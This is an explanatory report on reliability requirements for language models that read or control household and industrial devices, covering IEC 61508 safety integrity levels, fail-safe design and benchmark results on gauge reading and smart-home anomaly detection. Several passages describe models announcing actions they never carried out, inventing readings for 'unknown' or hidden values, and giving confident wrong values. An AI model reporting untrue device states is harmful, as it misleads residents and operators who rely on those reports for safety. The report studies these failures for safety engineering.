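# Reliability requirements for language models that read or control physical devices in safety-critical settings

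## What does it mean for a language model to read or control a physical device?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text in response to a prompt. Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT are examples. Text cannot operate a device by itself, but ordinary software can pass a sensor reading to the model as words or numbers and turn a line of the model's output into a command for a machine. With this software, a model can report that a door is unlocked and can lock it. The same arrangement works for a thermostat, a gas valve, a warehouse robot or a factory pump.

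Computers controlled such devices long before language models existed, mostly through fixed rules, such as starting the boiler if the room falls below 19 degrees. A language model accepts almost any wording, so nobody has to learn a list of commands, but its output is less predictable. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

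One example is a home with a motorised lock on the front door, a smoke alarm in the hall, and a kitchen gas detector beside a valve that can shut off the gas. A small computer, called a hub, keeps a record of all four devices and can send commands to the lock and the valve. The residents talk to the hub through a language model.

### One request, from voice to bolt

A resident says, "Lock up, I'm going to bed." The details of what happens next differ between products. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation program, publishes its interfaces, so anyone can trace how it handles the request.

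Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* divides the handling of a spoken request into four stages: detecting the wake word, turning speech into text, recognising what the person wants, and turning the answer back into speech. The language model is used in the third stage and works from the transcript. If the speech software mishears "front door" as "back door", the model has no recording to check the transcript against.

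Before the model receives a request, the hub checks it for a sentence trigger, a phrase that the household has programmed in advance. If one matches, the hub answers without the model, according to Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, the page on connecting Claude models. A household could set such a trigger to make "lock up" work the same way every night, but the household in the illustrative home has not.

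The transcript goes to the model with instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a named operation with a description and some fields to fill in. Home Assistant's built-in tools work only on devices that the household has exposed to the assistant, and they exclude administrative tasks. Households can add their own tools. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* describes how a script, such as one that locks the door and turns off the lights, becomes a tool that the model can call directly. According to the same page, the model needs a good description of the script to call it at the right times.

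The model now produces a structured command. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists the standard ones, including HassTurnOn, HassTurnOff and HassGetState, with fields such as the device's name, area and class. The list has no command for locking. Instead, HassTurnOn locks a lock and HassTurnOff unlocks it, so the model has to translate "Lock up" into HassTurnOn with the name of the front-door lock.

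The hub checks the command against a schema, which specifies the fields the tool accepts and what they may contain. This check catches a malformed command, but not a well-formed command for the wrong door. If the command passes, the hub sends it to the lock, and the motor drives the bolt. The hub then returns a result or an error to the model, which can call another tool or finish. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows up to ten such rounds per request. When the model finishes, it writes a reply, and the speaker in the bedroom announces that the front door is locked.

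### Where the reported state and the door can part

That reply is based on the device state, which is the condition the hub has on record. The resident cares about the door's physical condition, which usually matches the record.

A model's reading of a device can be out of date. Under Home Assistant's *Lock entity*, developers supply a lock's properties from memory only, and a separate routine fetches new data from the device. The answer to "is the door locked?" is therefore only as current as the last update. The possible states include locking, locked, jammed, and "unknown", which means the lock has supplied no reading.

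The model can also receive a report of success before the device has finished moving. In at least one version of Home Assistant's code, the hub waits 0.2 seconds after issuing a command of this kind, long enough to catch some errors, and then lets the command finish in the background. A lock's motor may well need longer than that, so the bolt could still be moving, or about to jam, when the model receives the report. Some lock software also offers an "optimistic" mode, which changes the recorded state as soon as the command goes out, regardless of what the bolt does.

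Whether a lock is bolted is also separate from whether its door is closed. Google lists the lock state and the door state as separate values for developers, and the door state can be empty. Pigweed, an open-source collection of software for embedded devices, has a door-lock definition that ties the "door ajar" and "forced open" alarms to a door position sensor. A lock without that sensor can extend its bolt while the door is ajar and produce a "locked" record that is correct only for the bolt.

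Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, allows a lock to report uncertain or intermediate states. It has a value for a bolt that has only partly extended, and it permits an empty value when the lock cannot determine its position, for example after a power interruption. This helps only if the software passes that information to the model and the model includes it in its reply. If the model answers "all locked" when the record is "unknown", the user does not learn that a door may be unlocked.

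The model's reply can also differ from the hub's record. Home Assistant's troubleshooting advice covers cases where a model announces an action but never carries it out, which may happen because the limit on the model's output length is too low. In that case the hub correctly shows that the door is still unlocked, but the resident has been told it is locked and has no reason to check.

### Five roles, in order of authority

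People give language models several jobs involving physical devices, such as locking a door on request. The table lists five, with illustrative examples, from the least authority to the most.

| Role | In a home | In industry |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and reporting | Answers whether the front door is locked | Summarises a night's pump readings for the shift manager |
| Advising | Suggests replacing an old gas detector | Recommends taking a compressor out of service for maintenance |
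| Writing automations that run later | Writes a rule that locks the door at 11 every night | Drafts control code for a conveyor, which an engineer then loads |
| Sending commands | Locks the door when a resident asks | Sends a warehouse robot to a shelf |
| Controlling continuously in a loop | Reads the room temperature every minute and adjusts the heating | Reads the pressure in a tank and keeps moving a valve to hold it steady |

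What changes from one row to the next is how much stands between a mistake by the model and the physical world. A model that only reads or advises has no means of operating a device, an arrangement that engineers can describe as advisory-only. A person must act on the mistake before it does harm. (Going to sleep behind an unlocked door counts as acting on it.)

Where automations belong in this order is debatable. Someone can inspect a written rule before it runs, which is a reason to rank it below a command that takes effect at once. But a rule persists, so a flawed one can repeat its error every night without anyone requesting it, perhaps while everyone is asleep. If a model can both write a rule and activate it without review, it has at least as much authority as a model that sends commands one at a time.

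In a continuous loop, the model reads, acts, reads the result and acts again, with no person involved between actions. An error in one cycle changes the starting conditions for the next. The model must also act in time, since a correct adjustment to a valve is no use if it arrives after the pressure has passed the limit. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

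In software, a language model's tools determine whether it can only read a device or also control it. Home Assistant lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and treats an unlabeled tool as the least safe kind, which can write and can change or remove things. The labels help the model decide when to call a tool but don't prevent it from calling one, so a household that never wants the model to unlock the door has to give it no way to do so.

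### What counts as safe

A function is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage, so closing a gas valve during a leak qualifies but playing music in the kitchen does not.

Safety engineers also separate control functions from safety functions. A control function is what a system does in normal operation, such as holding a temperature or locking a door on request. A safety function prevents or limits harm when something goes wrong. The distinction applies to the task rather than the device. The same gas valve performs a control function when a resident asks the assistant to shut off the gas before a holiday, and a safety function when it closes because the detector senses a leak. People use control functions every day and notice when they fail, but a safety function may sit idle for years and then have one chance to work. This is why the international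 standard IEC 61508 sets numerical reliability targets for safety functions.

Reliability, safety and security are different properties, as an electronic door lock illustrates. Reliability is the ability to do a job consistently over a stated period. A lock whose motor stalls on cold mornings is unreliable, even if it never hurts anyone. Safety, in the definition that CISA takes from the US standards institute NIST, is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage to property or the environment. A lock can work reliably and still be unsafe if only its hub can draw back the bolt, because a fire that destroys the hub could trap people inside. Security is protection against unauthorised access and use. A lock that opens for anyone who shouts a command through the letterbox is insecure, even if its motor never fails.

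A device's safe state is the condition it should reach when control is lost, and the right one depends on the hazard. A front door should open for anyone trying to leave during a fire but stay shut against an intruder. Makers of electric locks offer both "fail-safe" locks, which release in a power cut, and "fail-secure" locks, which stay locked. A common solution is an inside handle that draws back the bolt by hand, which lets people out without electricity and doesn't help an intruder outside.

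The other devices in the illustrative home have their own safe states. The gas valve's safe state is closed. A smoke alarm that can no longer detect smoke should sound a warning, because its silence could be mistaken for the absence of a fire. The safe state for heating depends on the weather, since turning it off is harmless in summer but can burst the pipes in a hard frost. "If in doubt, turn everything off" is therefore a poor rule for a household assistant. "If in doubt, lock everything" is also a poor rule, because locking the doors can be right at bedtime but wrong ten minutes later if the smoke alarm sounds.

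In workplaces and public infrastructure, such equipment is called operational technology (OT). The NIST definition, which CISA uses, covers programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial control systems, building management, fire control and physical access control, so an electronic lock on an office door and a fire panel in the lobby are both OT. CISA and its partners wrote for the owners of critical infrastructure, but the lock and alarm in the illustrative home do the same work on a smaller scale.

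### Where such systems are in use in late 2026

Language models have gone further in homes than in factories. Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini for Home, and *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a November 2026 update that should make it handle complex commands more reliably. The update follows complaints about tasks as simple as turning off the bedroom lights. When several devices match a request, Gemini can now ask which one the person meant. Early-access tools also let personal AI agents create and update household automations, which makes the third role in the table available to ordinary users. Amazon's Alexa+ is a similar assistant, and Home Assistant lets a household choose between models from several companies or run one locally.

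In *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, Zhou (2026) reviewed research on home systems up to 8 November 2026. Zhou recommends a design that recurs in this research, in which the language model interprets the request and proposes actions, and fixed-rule software checks them and carries them out. Models with around a billion parameters, small by current standards, can now do the language model's part on a home gateway without sending speech to a remote server. Zhou also found that existing benchmarks rely on virtual or simulated homes, so they cannot replace evaluation in real ones.

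Industrial plants have mostly used language models away from the machinery. CISA guidance from December 2025 sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that ranks the parts of a plant from field sensors and valves (level 0) up to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive machine learning, for tasks such as detecting a fault in a motor. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant, which places them largely in the first two roles. These are only the typical uses, and the guidance already covers AI that updates control logic.

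The fifth role is found in robots. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a plan for a language model to interpret a robot's sensors, tell the robot what to do next, and receive feedback on what happened. In that undated article, Sathishkumar Balasubramanian, a manager at the chip-design software company Siemens EDA, calls most of what he has seen a prototype and reports nothing in mass use. His caution carries some weight because most of the people in the article work for companies that stand to gain from such robots. A robotics laboratory at Arizona State University has moved from plain language models to vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. Such a model can skip the step of turning a sentence into a structured command, which removes a convenient place to check what the robot is about to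 do.

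## How reliable must a safety-critical device be?

How reliable a lock, an alarm or a valve must be depends on the accident it should prevent, so engineers work out a tolerable failure rate for each safety function. Their usual guide is the standard IEC 61508, which covers safety functions that depend on electrical or electronic equipment, including computers. The current edition is the second, from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third.

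### From a hazard to a number

The method compares how often an accident would happen with nothing to stop it and how often people are prepared to let it happen. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, sets out the arithmetic for a function that waits for a demand, such as one that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Brown worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. The formula is:

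PFD = tolerable accident frequency ÷ accident frequency without the safety function

Suppose that a dangerous gas leak occurs in the illustrative home 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, and that every such leak would cause an accident if the shut-off valve stayed open. If the tolerable accident rate is 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years, the PFD of the gas detector and valve together must be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002. The system may therefore fail to shut off the gas in no more than one leak in 500. These numbers are illustrative, like all the others for this home.

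IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. The bands in this table apply to functions that are called on no more than once a year.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Worst case in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | Fails almost 1 time in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | Fails almost 1 time in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | Fails almost 1 time in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | Fails almost 1 time in 10,000 |

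The gas function's 0.002 falls in SIL 2. A system that meets SIL 2 may still be too unreliable for this home, because the band extends to almost 0.01. With a PFD of 0.009, the home would have 0.00045 accidents a year, four and a half times the tolerable rate. The designer therefore has to meet the calculated figure as well as the band. The band also determines how strict the development work must be.

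The result depends heavily on the two frequencies. If only one leak in ten would meet a flame or a spark, the accident rate without protection drops to 0.005 a year, the PFD can rise to 0.02, and SIL 1 is enough. If leaks are ten times as common as assumed, the PFD must be 0.0002, which requires SIL 3.

The tolerable rate is also a social judgement, so engineers cannot measure it. IEC 61508 does not specify a rate. Brown's list of things to consider includes the regulator's guidelines, legal requirements, industry standards and the views of the people exposed to the danger.

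Engineers who lack good frequency estimates can instead use a risk graph, which gives a SIL without any division. There is one in *Functional Safety in the Process Industry*, a reference sheet from the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The user answers questions about how bad the injury could be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the event is.

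### Functions in constant use

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) makes little sense for a function that operates continuously. Brown's example is a control loop that must always keep a temperature below an upper limit. A dangerous failure there can start an accident immediately, not only when a rare demand occurs. For functions needed continuously or more than once a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. In this table, 10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000.

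| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case in the band, about one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours (11,400 years) |

The two scales roughly match at one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.1 fails on average 0.1 times a year, or about 10⁻⁵ times per hour (a year has 8,760 hours).

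A language model's accuracy score can't be compared with either table without knowing how often the model has to act. A model that makes the right decision 99.9% of the time has an error rate of 0.001. For an event that occurs once in 20 years, that rate would be low enough for SIL 2, at least numerically. A model that adjusts a device every minute with the same error rate would make a mistake about every 17 hours. To stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, it would have to make fewer than one dangerous error per 6 million decisions. Many errors would be harmless, and the next reading would correct some others, so its overall error rate could be higher. How much higher depends on the device and on how quickly a wrong setting does harm.

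### The target covers the whole chain

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects the hazard to the part that acts on it. HSE also counts the power supply and any other utility it needs as part of the function. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, which reproduces an explanation by the IEC, the standard's publisher, states that software has no SIL on its own. A developer can claim only that the software is suitable for use in a particular function at a given SIL.

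In the illustrative home, the combined PFD of the detector, the hub and the valve must not exceed 0.002. Suppose the detector's PFD is 0.0008, the hub's is 0.0002 and the valve's is 0.0015. Each is below 0.002, but the function fails if any one part fails. For small, independent probabilities, the total is close to the sum, which is 0.0025, so the system misses its target. HSE notes that the actuator, here the valve with its motor or spring, is often the least reliable part of such a chain.

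Testing the valve more often could close the gap. A stuck valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it, so engineers carry out proof tests, which look for hidden faults. Pepperl+Fuchs gives a formula for a single device with no backup:

PFD = rate of hidden dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault has, on average, been there for half the test interval when a test finds it. If valves like this one stick 0.003 times a year, a yearly test gives the 0.0015 above. A test every six months halves that to 0.00075 and brings the whole chain to 0.00175, which is within the target. If a household never tests its valve, the valve's PFD rises every year.

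Suppose the hub uses a language model to decide whether to close the valve. The model becomes part of the chain, and its failures count against the same allowance. If it wrongly leaves the valve open in one of every 100 leaks, the PFD is at least 0.01 even if the detector and valve never fail. The expected accident rate is then at least 0.0005 a year, five times the tolerable rate.

### Why software needs more than a failure rate

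The spring in a gas valve can corrode until it breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will break, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of valves can estimate how often it happens. Engineers call this a random failure. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design, specification, manufacture or instructions. Suppose a programmer wrote the hub's software so that a disconnected gas detector counts as a reading of zero. Until someone changes the code, a disconnected detector in any home with that software will leave the valve open during a leak. Replacing the hub with a new one of the same model would not remove the fault.

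Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. According to the IEC explanation that Omron reproduces, conventional reliability statistics are not widely accepted for systematic failures. A developer can generally show numerically that the target is met only for random hardware failures, and assessors have to judge the software by other means.

Duplicating a device protects against independent failures but not against faults that both copies share. If two valves in a row each have a PFD of 0.01 and fail independently, the chance that both stick is 0.0001. But two hubs with the same code will both treat the loose cable as zero, so the second adds no protection against that fault. Ron Bell, an HSE engineer who chaired the IEC's working group on functional safety, called systematic and common-cause failures the limiting factor on safety integrity. In a common-cause failure,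 one event, such as a power cut, disables several devices together. A second team can write different software for the second hub, but Bell was doubtful about this because most mistakes are in the specification, and both teams would work from it.

IEC 61508 therefore regulates how people develop software. Bell, describing a draft of the standard, explained that its tables grade development methods for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The tables cover formal methods, in which developers specify a program mathematically, modular design, and coding standards. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the related standard for process plants, requires an assessment of the safety system before the hazard is present. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team.

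Bell traced these rules to the 1980s, when companies were moving safety functions onto computers. Investigators found inadequate safety requirements, poor software validation and thin documentation. Testing was necessary but could not make up for these failings. Brazendale (1995) pointed out that nobody can fully test a computer-based system, and that an untested set of inputs might make it open a valve at the wrong time.

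A developer who meets every requirement for a SIL may also claim to have met its numerical target. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), allows this claim while accepting that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, called the subject controversial and wrote that IEC 61508 deliberately ignores these probabilities. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of how suitable a component is for a function at a given SIL. Developers can follow this approach in practice, but a PFD in a safety report may leave out the most likely reason for the system to fail.

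Language models do not fit this scheme well. A model's parameters do not wear out, so its errors count as systematic. But most models' output is partly random, so the same request can succeed nine times and fail the tenth, much as a worn part might. The required methods also depend on a reviewer being able to compare the code with a specification. A model's behaviour comes from training, and no reviewer can read its billions of parameters as a design. Asking the same model twice is also a poor substitute for a second valve, because both answers come from the same training.

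### The limit on credit for an ordinary controller

Everyday control systems also affect the calculation, because their failures can create the hazards that a safety function must handle. IEC 61508 forbids anyone to claim that a control system has a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (one failure in 100,000 hours) unless the system was built to the standard. Brown explains that without this limit, a designer could make an unrealistic claim for the controller and then install a weaker safety system. IEC 61511 has the same limit.

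A designer must allow for at least one dangerous failure of the controller per 100,000 hours (a little over 11 years), or about 0.088 a year. This limit restricts what the designer may assume, and a real controller may fail more or less often. HSE expects operating experience, reliability analysis or industry data to support even a figure within the limit.

Pepperl+Fuchs defines a basic process control system as one that responds to signals from equipment or an operator and generates outputs that make the equipment run as desired. A language model that sends commands, for example by reading a thermostat and adjusting the boiler, meets this definition. Unless its developers have followed the standard, the limit applies to it regardless of its benchmark scores or how long it has run without an accident. HSE advises treating direct control by any "learning system" as novel and assessing the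 risks accordingly. That guidance dates from when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, long before anyone proposed using a language model for control.

The limit can raise the reliability required of other devices in the home. Suppose the household lets the model open the gas valve as well as close it, and each dangerous failure of the model causes one dangerous leak, perhaps by restoring the gas while a burner is on but unlit. The designer must then add 0.088 leaks a year to the original 0.05, for a total of about 0.138. The required PFD falls from 0.002 to about 0.0007, which moves the gas function from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A better analysis might relax the pessimistic assumption of one leak per failure. Even so, letting the model open the valve, a convenience with no safety benefit, may require the detector and valve to be almost three times as reliable.

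The household could instead use the model as a safeguard that watches the gas reading and closes the valve. IEC 61511 allows a risk assessment to credit an ordinary control system in this role with reducing risk by less than a factor of 10. The calculation must therefore assume that the model stops fewer than nine leaks in ten, while the home needs a system that stops 499 in 500. HSE is stricter. It advises counting the controller's failure as a possible cause of an accident and giving the controller no credit as protection. For comparison, HSE typically puts the probability that a human operator fails to take the right action on demand at 0.1. The lowest it considers achievable is 0.01, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

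Building the model to the standard would lift the limit, but good test results alone are not enough to meet the standard. The draft third edition covers some AI software under conditions that belong with the other standards for AI.

### What a failure rate leaves out

IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a SIL, the response time, the safe state, whether the system acts by cutting or applying power, and what it does when it detects a fault in itself. Product and building rules for smoke alarms and exits follow similar principles, mostly by setting direct requirements for the equipment. In the United States, the main rules are UL 217 for smoke alarms, NFPA 72 for alarm installation, and NFPA 101 for escape from buildings. European counterparts include EN 14604 for smoke alarms and EN 179 and EN 1125 for exit hardware. The exact requirements depend on the edition and on what each state or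 country has adopted.

The hazard determines how quickly a safety device must respond. Brown defines "process safety time" as the time between a failure in the equipment or its controller and the accident that would follow if the safety function did nothing. If leaking gas takes ten minutes to reach an explosive level in a kitchen, then detection, decision and valve movement must all fit within ten minutes, with a margin. Laboratories that test smoke alarms to UL 217 burn materials such as wood and polyurethane foam and check that the alarm responds in time. A language model's delay varies with the length of its output and the load on the server, so a model that averages two seconds may still occasionally take ten minutes or fail to answer at all.

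**Power and internet.** A PFD of 0.002 allows about 17.5 hours of downtime a year across the whole gas function. If the valve could close only after a remote language model approved it, an internet connection that was down for two hours a month would alone exceed that allowance. A fire can also cut the power or destroy the router, so outages are more likely when protection is needed. HSE's guidance calls for protective systems that survive the effects of the hazard they guard against. NFPA 72 generally requires a backup power source for mains-powered smoke alarms in homes, and an ordinary smoke alarm detects smoke and sounds without an internet connection.

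HSE recommends actuators that move to the safe position when they lose power or signal. In the illustrative home, electricity can hold the gas valve open against a spring, so that a power cut closes it. For an exit door, the safe position is usually unlocked. NFPA 101 generally requires that people inside can open an exit door without a key, a tool or special knowledge. It allows some locks that delay opening, typically for 15 seconds, but these must release if the power fails or if the fire alarm or sprinklers operate. EN 179 covers exit devices with a lever handle or push pad, and EN 1125 covers panic bars. A door that opens only when someone asks a language model would defeat the purpose of these rules, because a guest may not know what to say.

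A drawback of failing towards the safe state is that equipment can shut down when nothing is wrong. Bell noted that safer designs often have more of these spurious trips. A spring-closed gas valve turns off the heating in every power cut. After a few winter nights without heating, a resident may well wedge the valve open. IEC 61511 calls for designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips along with the safety target.

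A safety-critical device should also detect its own faults. UL 217 requires battery-powered smoke alarms to give an audible warning when the battery runs low. Industrial sensors often use a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, where 4 represents the lowest reading. A broken wire carries no current, so the controller can tell it from a low reading. With this scheme, the hub would have detected the loose cable that it treated as zero gas. For continuous functions with no backup channel, IEC 61508 requires self-checks to be fast enough for the system to reach a safe state before an accident can happen.

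A computer can have a watchdog, a separate device that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the resets stop, the watchdog can cut power to the outputs and put the equipment in its safe state. A watchdog would detect that a language model had frozen or lost its connection, but not that it had reported no gas in the kitchen while the detector was reporting a leak, if the reply arrived on time and in the correct format.

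## How well do language models read sensors, gauges and device states?

A watchdog cannot detect when a language model has misread a sensor, so safety depends partly on how often the model makes such errors. Reading can take three forms. The hub in the illustrative home can give the model a line of text, such as "gas detector: 0". A camera can supply a picture of a pressure gauge or of someone at the door. A resident can also ask whether anything in the house is wrong, which requires the model to judge dozens of readings together.

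### Readings that arrive as text

A model that receives a reading as text only has to repeat the number, so many errors occur before the reading reaches the model. A gas reading, like the lock's recorded state, can be out of date, and if the hub sends it without a timestamp, the model can't distinguish an hour-old zero from a current one. The model can make this worse by relying on its earlier output that the door was locked instead of querying the hub again.

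When data is missing, a language model can invent a reading. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as smart-home assistants, includes motion sensors that can report "timeout", "unavailable" or "unknown" as well as motion or no motion. A model that treats "timeout", "unavailable" or "unknown" as "nobody is there" has made up an answer, as has one that says whether a lock in the "unknown" state is locked.

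The model also needs the unit of each reading. A gas reading of 10 could mean 10 parts per million, which is negligible, or 10% of the lowest concentration that can explode, which is a common alarm level. If the hub sends only "10", the model has to guess the unit.

The model can also attach a correct value to the wrong device. One snapshot of a home in SmartBench covers 62 devices in about 3,400 characters, so the state of the front door may be a few words away from the state of the garage door. Event logs can be much longer, and language models tend to use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information near the beginning or end.

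### Dials, clocks and meters on camera

Many older instruments have no data connection, so a person has to read them or a camera has to record them. To read a dial, a model must pick out the right instrument, locate the needle, work out what each mark on the scale represents and find the unit.

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on MeasureBench, a set of 1,272 real photographs of 26 kinds of instrument and 1,170 computer-generated images. An answer was correct if it had the right unit and a value within an accepted range, such as 64 ± 2 psi for one pressure gauge. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It gave the right unit for 96.2% of them but the right value for only 30.7%. It scored 80.2% on digital displays, 31.5% on dials, and 3.8% on instruments that combine several kinds of display, such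 as some water meters. The researchers had removed blurred and obstructed photographs, so poor photographs do not explain these scores.

Most errors were small. The models usually identified the instrument and used the right method to read it, but they placed the needle one mark off or miscounted the marks between two numbers. Some also gave familiar values too often. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the real clock photographs, and a smaller model from the same family tended to answer in multiples of ten. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training images probably show too few different times. A bias towards familiar values is a particular safety concern because unusual readings matter most.

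Detailed instructions for reading each instrument barely helped the models, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.6 percentage points. Letting them reason longer also made little difference. Older programs built specifically to read gauges did even worse on unfamiliar images, scoring at most 8.5% on the real dials.

Scores for reading analogue clocks have risen quickly since the 180-clock ClockBench test appeared in September 2025. The best model then read 13.3% correctly, against 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Qwen3-VL leads ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, an undated later leaderboard, with 39.4%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a top score of 50.1%. Models should reject clocks that show impossible times, but in the first round Grok 4 rejected 63.3% of all the clocks, when only 37 of the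 180 (about 21%) were invalid.

Google has reported the highest scores for reading industrial instruments. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 14 April 2026) announced a model for robots that read 86% of instruments correctly, compared with 23% for its predecessor. The score rose to 93% when the model could zoom in and run code to measure the needle's position. The task came from inspection rounds by Boston Dynamics' robot Spot. Google did not state in the announcement how many images it used or how close a reading had to be to count as correct. At 93%, a robot that reads 50 gauges on a round would get three or four wrong on average. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 30 July 2026) extended the task to ten types of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers, and reported that the new model outscored the others in Google's comparison.

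Independent researchers found far lower accuracy on images from working industrial sites. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested 24 models on 2,922 tasks with stains, haze, reflections, awkward camera angles and several gauges in one view. The best model gave both the right value and unit in 25.7% of cases, its best result from five runs. This does not contradict Google's 93%, because the images differ and the 24 models were general-purpose models without special training in industrial measurement. But a plant manager could not assume that a model with Google's score would do as well on the plant's own gauges.

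Shen and colleagues also traced the causes of the wrong values. The camera angle alone accounted for 20.7%, since an oblique view can shift the needle against the scale, partial obstruction for 18.3%, and combinations of problems for 37.1%. In some images the needle, the scale or the whole display was missing or hidden, so the correct response was to decline, but the models often gave a confident value anyway. For some oil-level gauges, they answered with unrelated words such as "STOP". An invented value is more dangerous than a refusal, because a refusal prompts someone to check the gauge.

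Moving needles are even harder for models to read. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, April 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 54 videos of instruments whose readings rose or fell steadily. To pass, a model had to keep its average error within 5% of the scale and follow the movement closely. The only passes were by GPT-5.4 Thinking, in two settings with a linear depth gauge. Some models repeated an old value while the needle moved, then jumped to a new one, even though the frames they received showed the movement. They could read a digital clock in the same video almost perfectly. An operator relying on such a model would see a steady number while the pressure in a tank rose, with no sign that the number was out of date.

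Models also misread scenes without instruments. When Google asked its older robotics model to point to items in a picture of tools, the model miscounted the hammers, missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that was not there. The April 2026 model got all of these right. The July model identified when an event occurred in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, but it was only 57.4% accurate at sorting video frames into five stages of a task's progress. A home camera that describes events at the front door needs similar abilities, and its description could wrongly include or omit a person.

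### Judging that something is wrong

A model can read every device correctly and still miss a problem. An air conditioner set to cool and a heater set to heat are each normal, but running both at once in the same room is probably a mistake.

Zou and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in March 2026 with 4,400 samples, half normal and half abnormal. In 2,000 samples, the model received a snapshot of the home. In the other 2,400, it received an event log averaging 400 entries and a brief description of the household, such as a night-shift worker's home.

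Some of the normal samples came from recordings in real homes. Because suitable recordings were scarce, GPT-5 wrote others based on everyday scenes, such as an office worker coming home at 18:30, unlocking the door and turning on the lights. GPT-5-mini checked the generated logs for impossible states and times, and people corrected the ones it flagged. In a manual review of 200 generated logs, 197 were sound.

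The researchers created the abnormal samples by making small changes to normal ones. In a snapshot, they might switch on the heater and the air conditioner together. In a log, they inserted, removed or delayed events, or altered a reading, so that, for example, a tap stayed on for hours or the humidity fell while a humidifier was running.

The study covered 13 models. The table shows the ten in the main comparison, with the share of abnormal samples that each model missed and the share of normal samples that it wrongly flagged. (The paper defines its false positive rate differently, but its published figures match this second measure.)

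| Model | Snapshots: missed | Snapshots: false alarms | Logs: missed | Logs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% | 47.2% | 9.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 31.1% | 5.5% | 51.2% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.1% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.0% | 41.8% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 18.0% | 55.5% | 21.7% |
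| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 21.9% | 16.3% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 7.4% | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.9% | 73.3% | 20.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 37.5% | 38.3% | 54.0% |

None of these models did well on both measures. GPT-5 raised few false alarms on snapshots but missed almost a third of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9% of the abnormal logs but flagged 78.2% of the normal ones. The other three models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, tested in a separate comparison of model sizes, and the middle-sized version classified every log as normal.

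The models were not much better at reading logs than a program that calls every log abnormal. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of problems caught. The best F1 score on logs was 67.6%, while the program would score 66.7% because half of the logs are abnormal.

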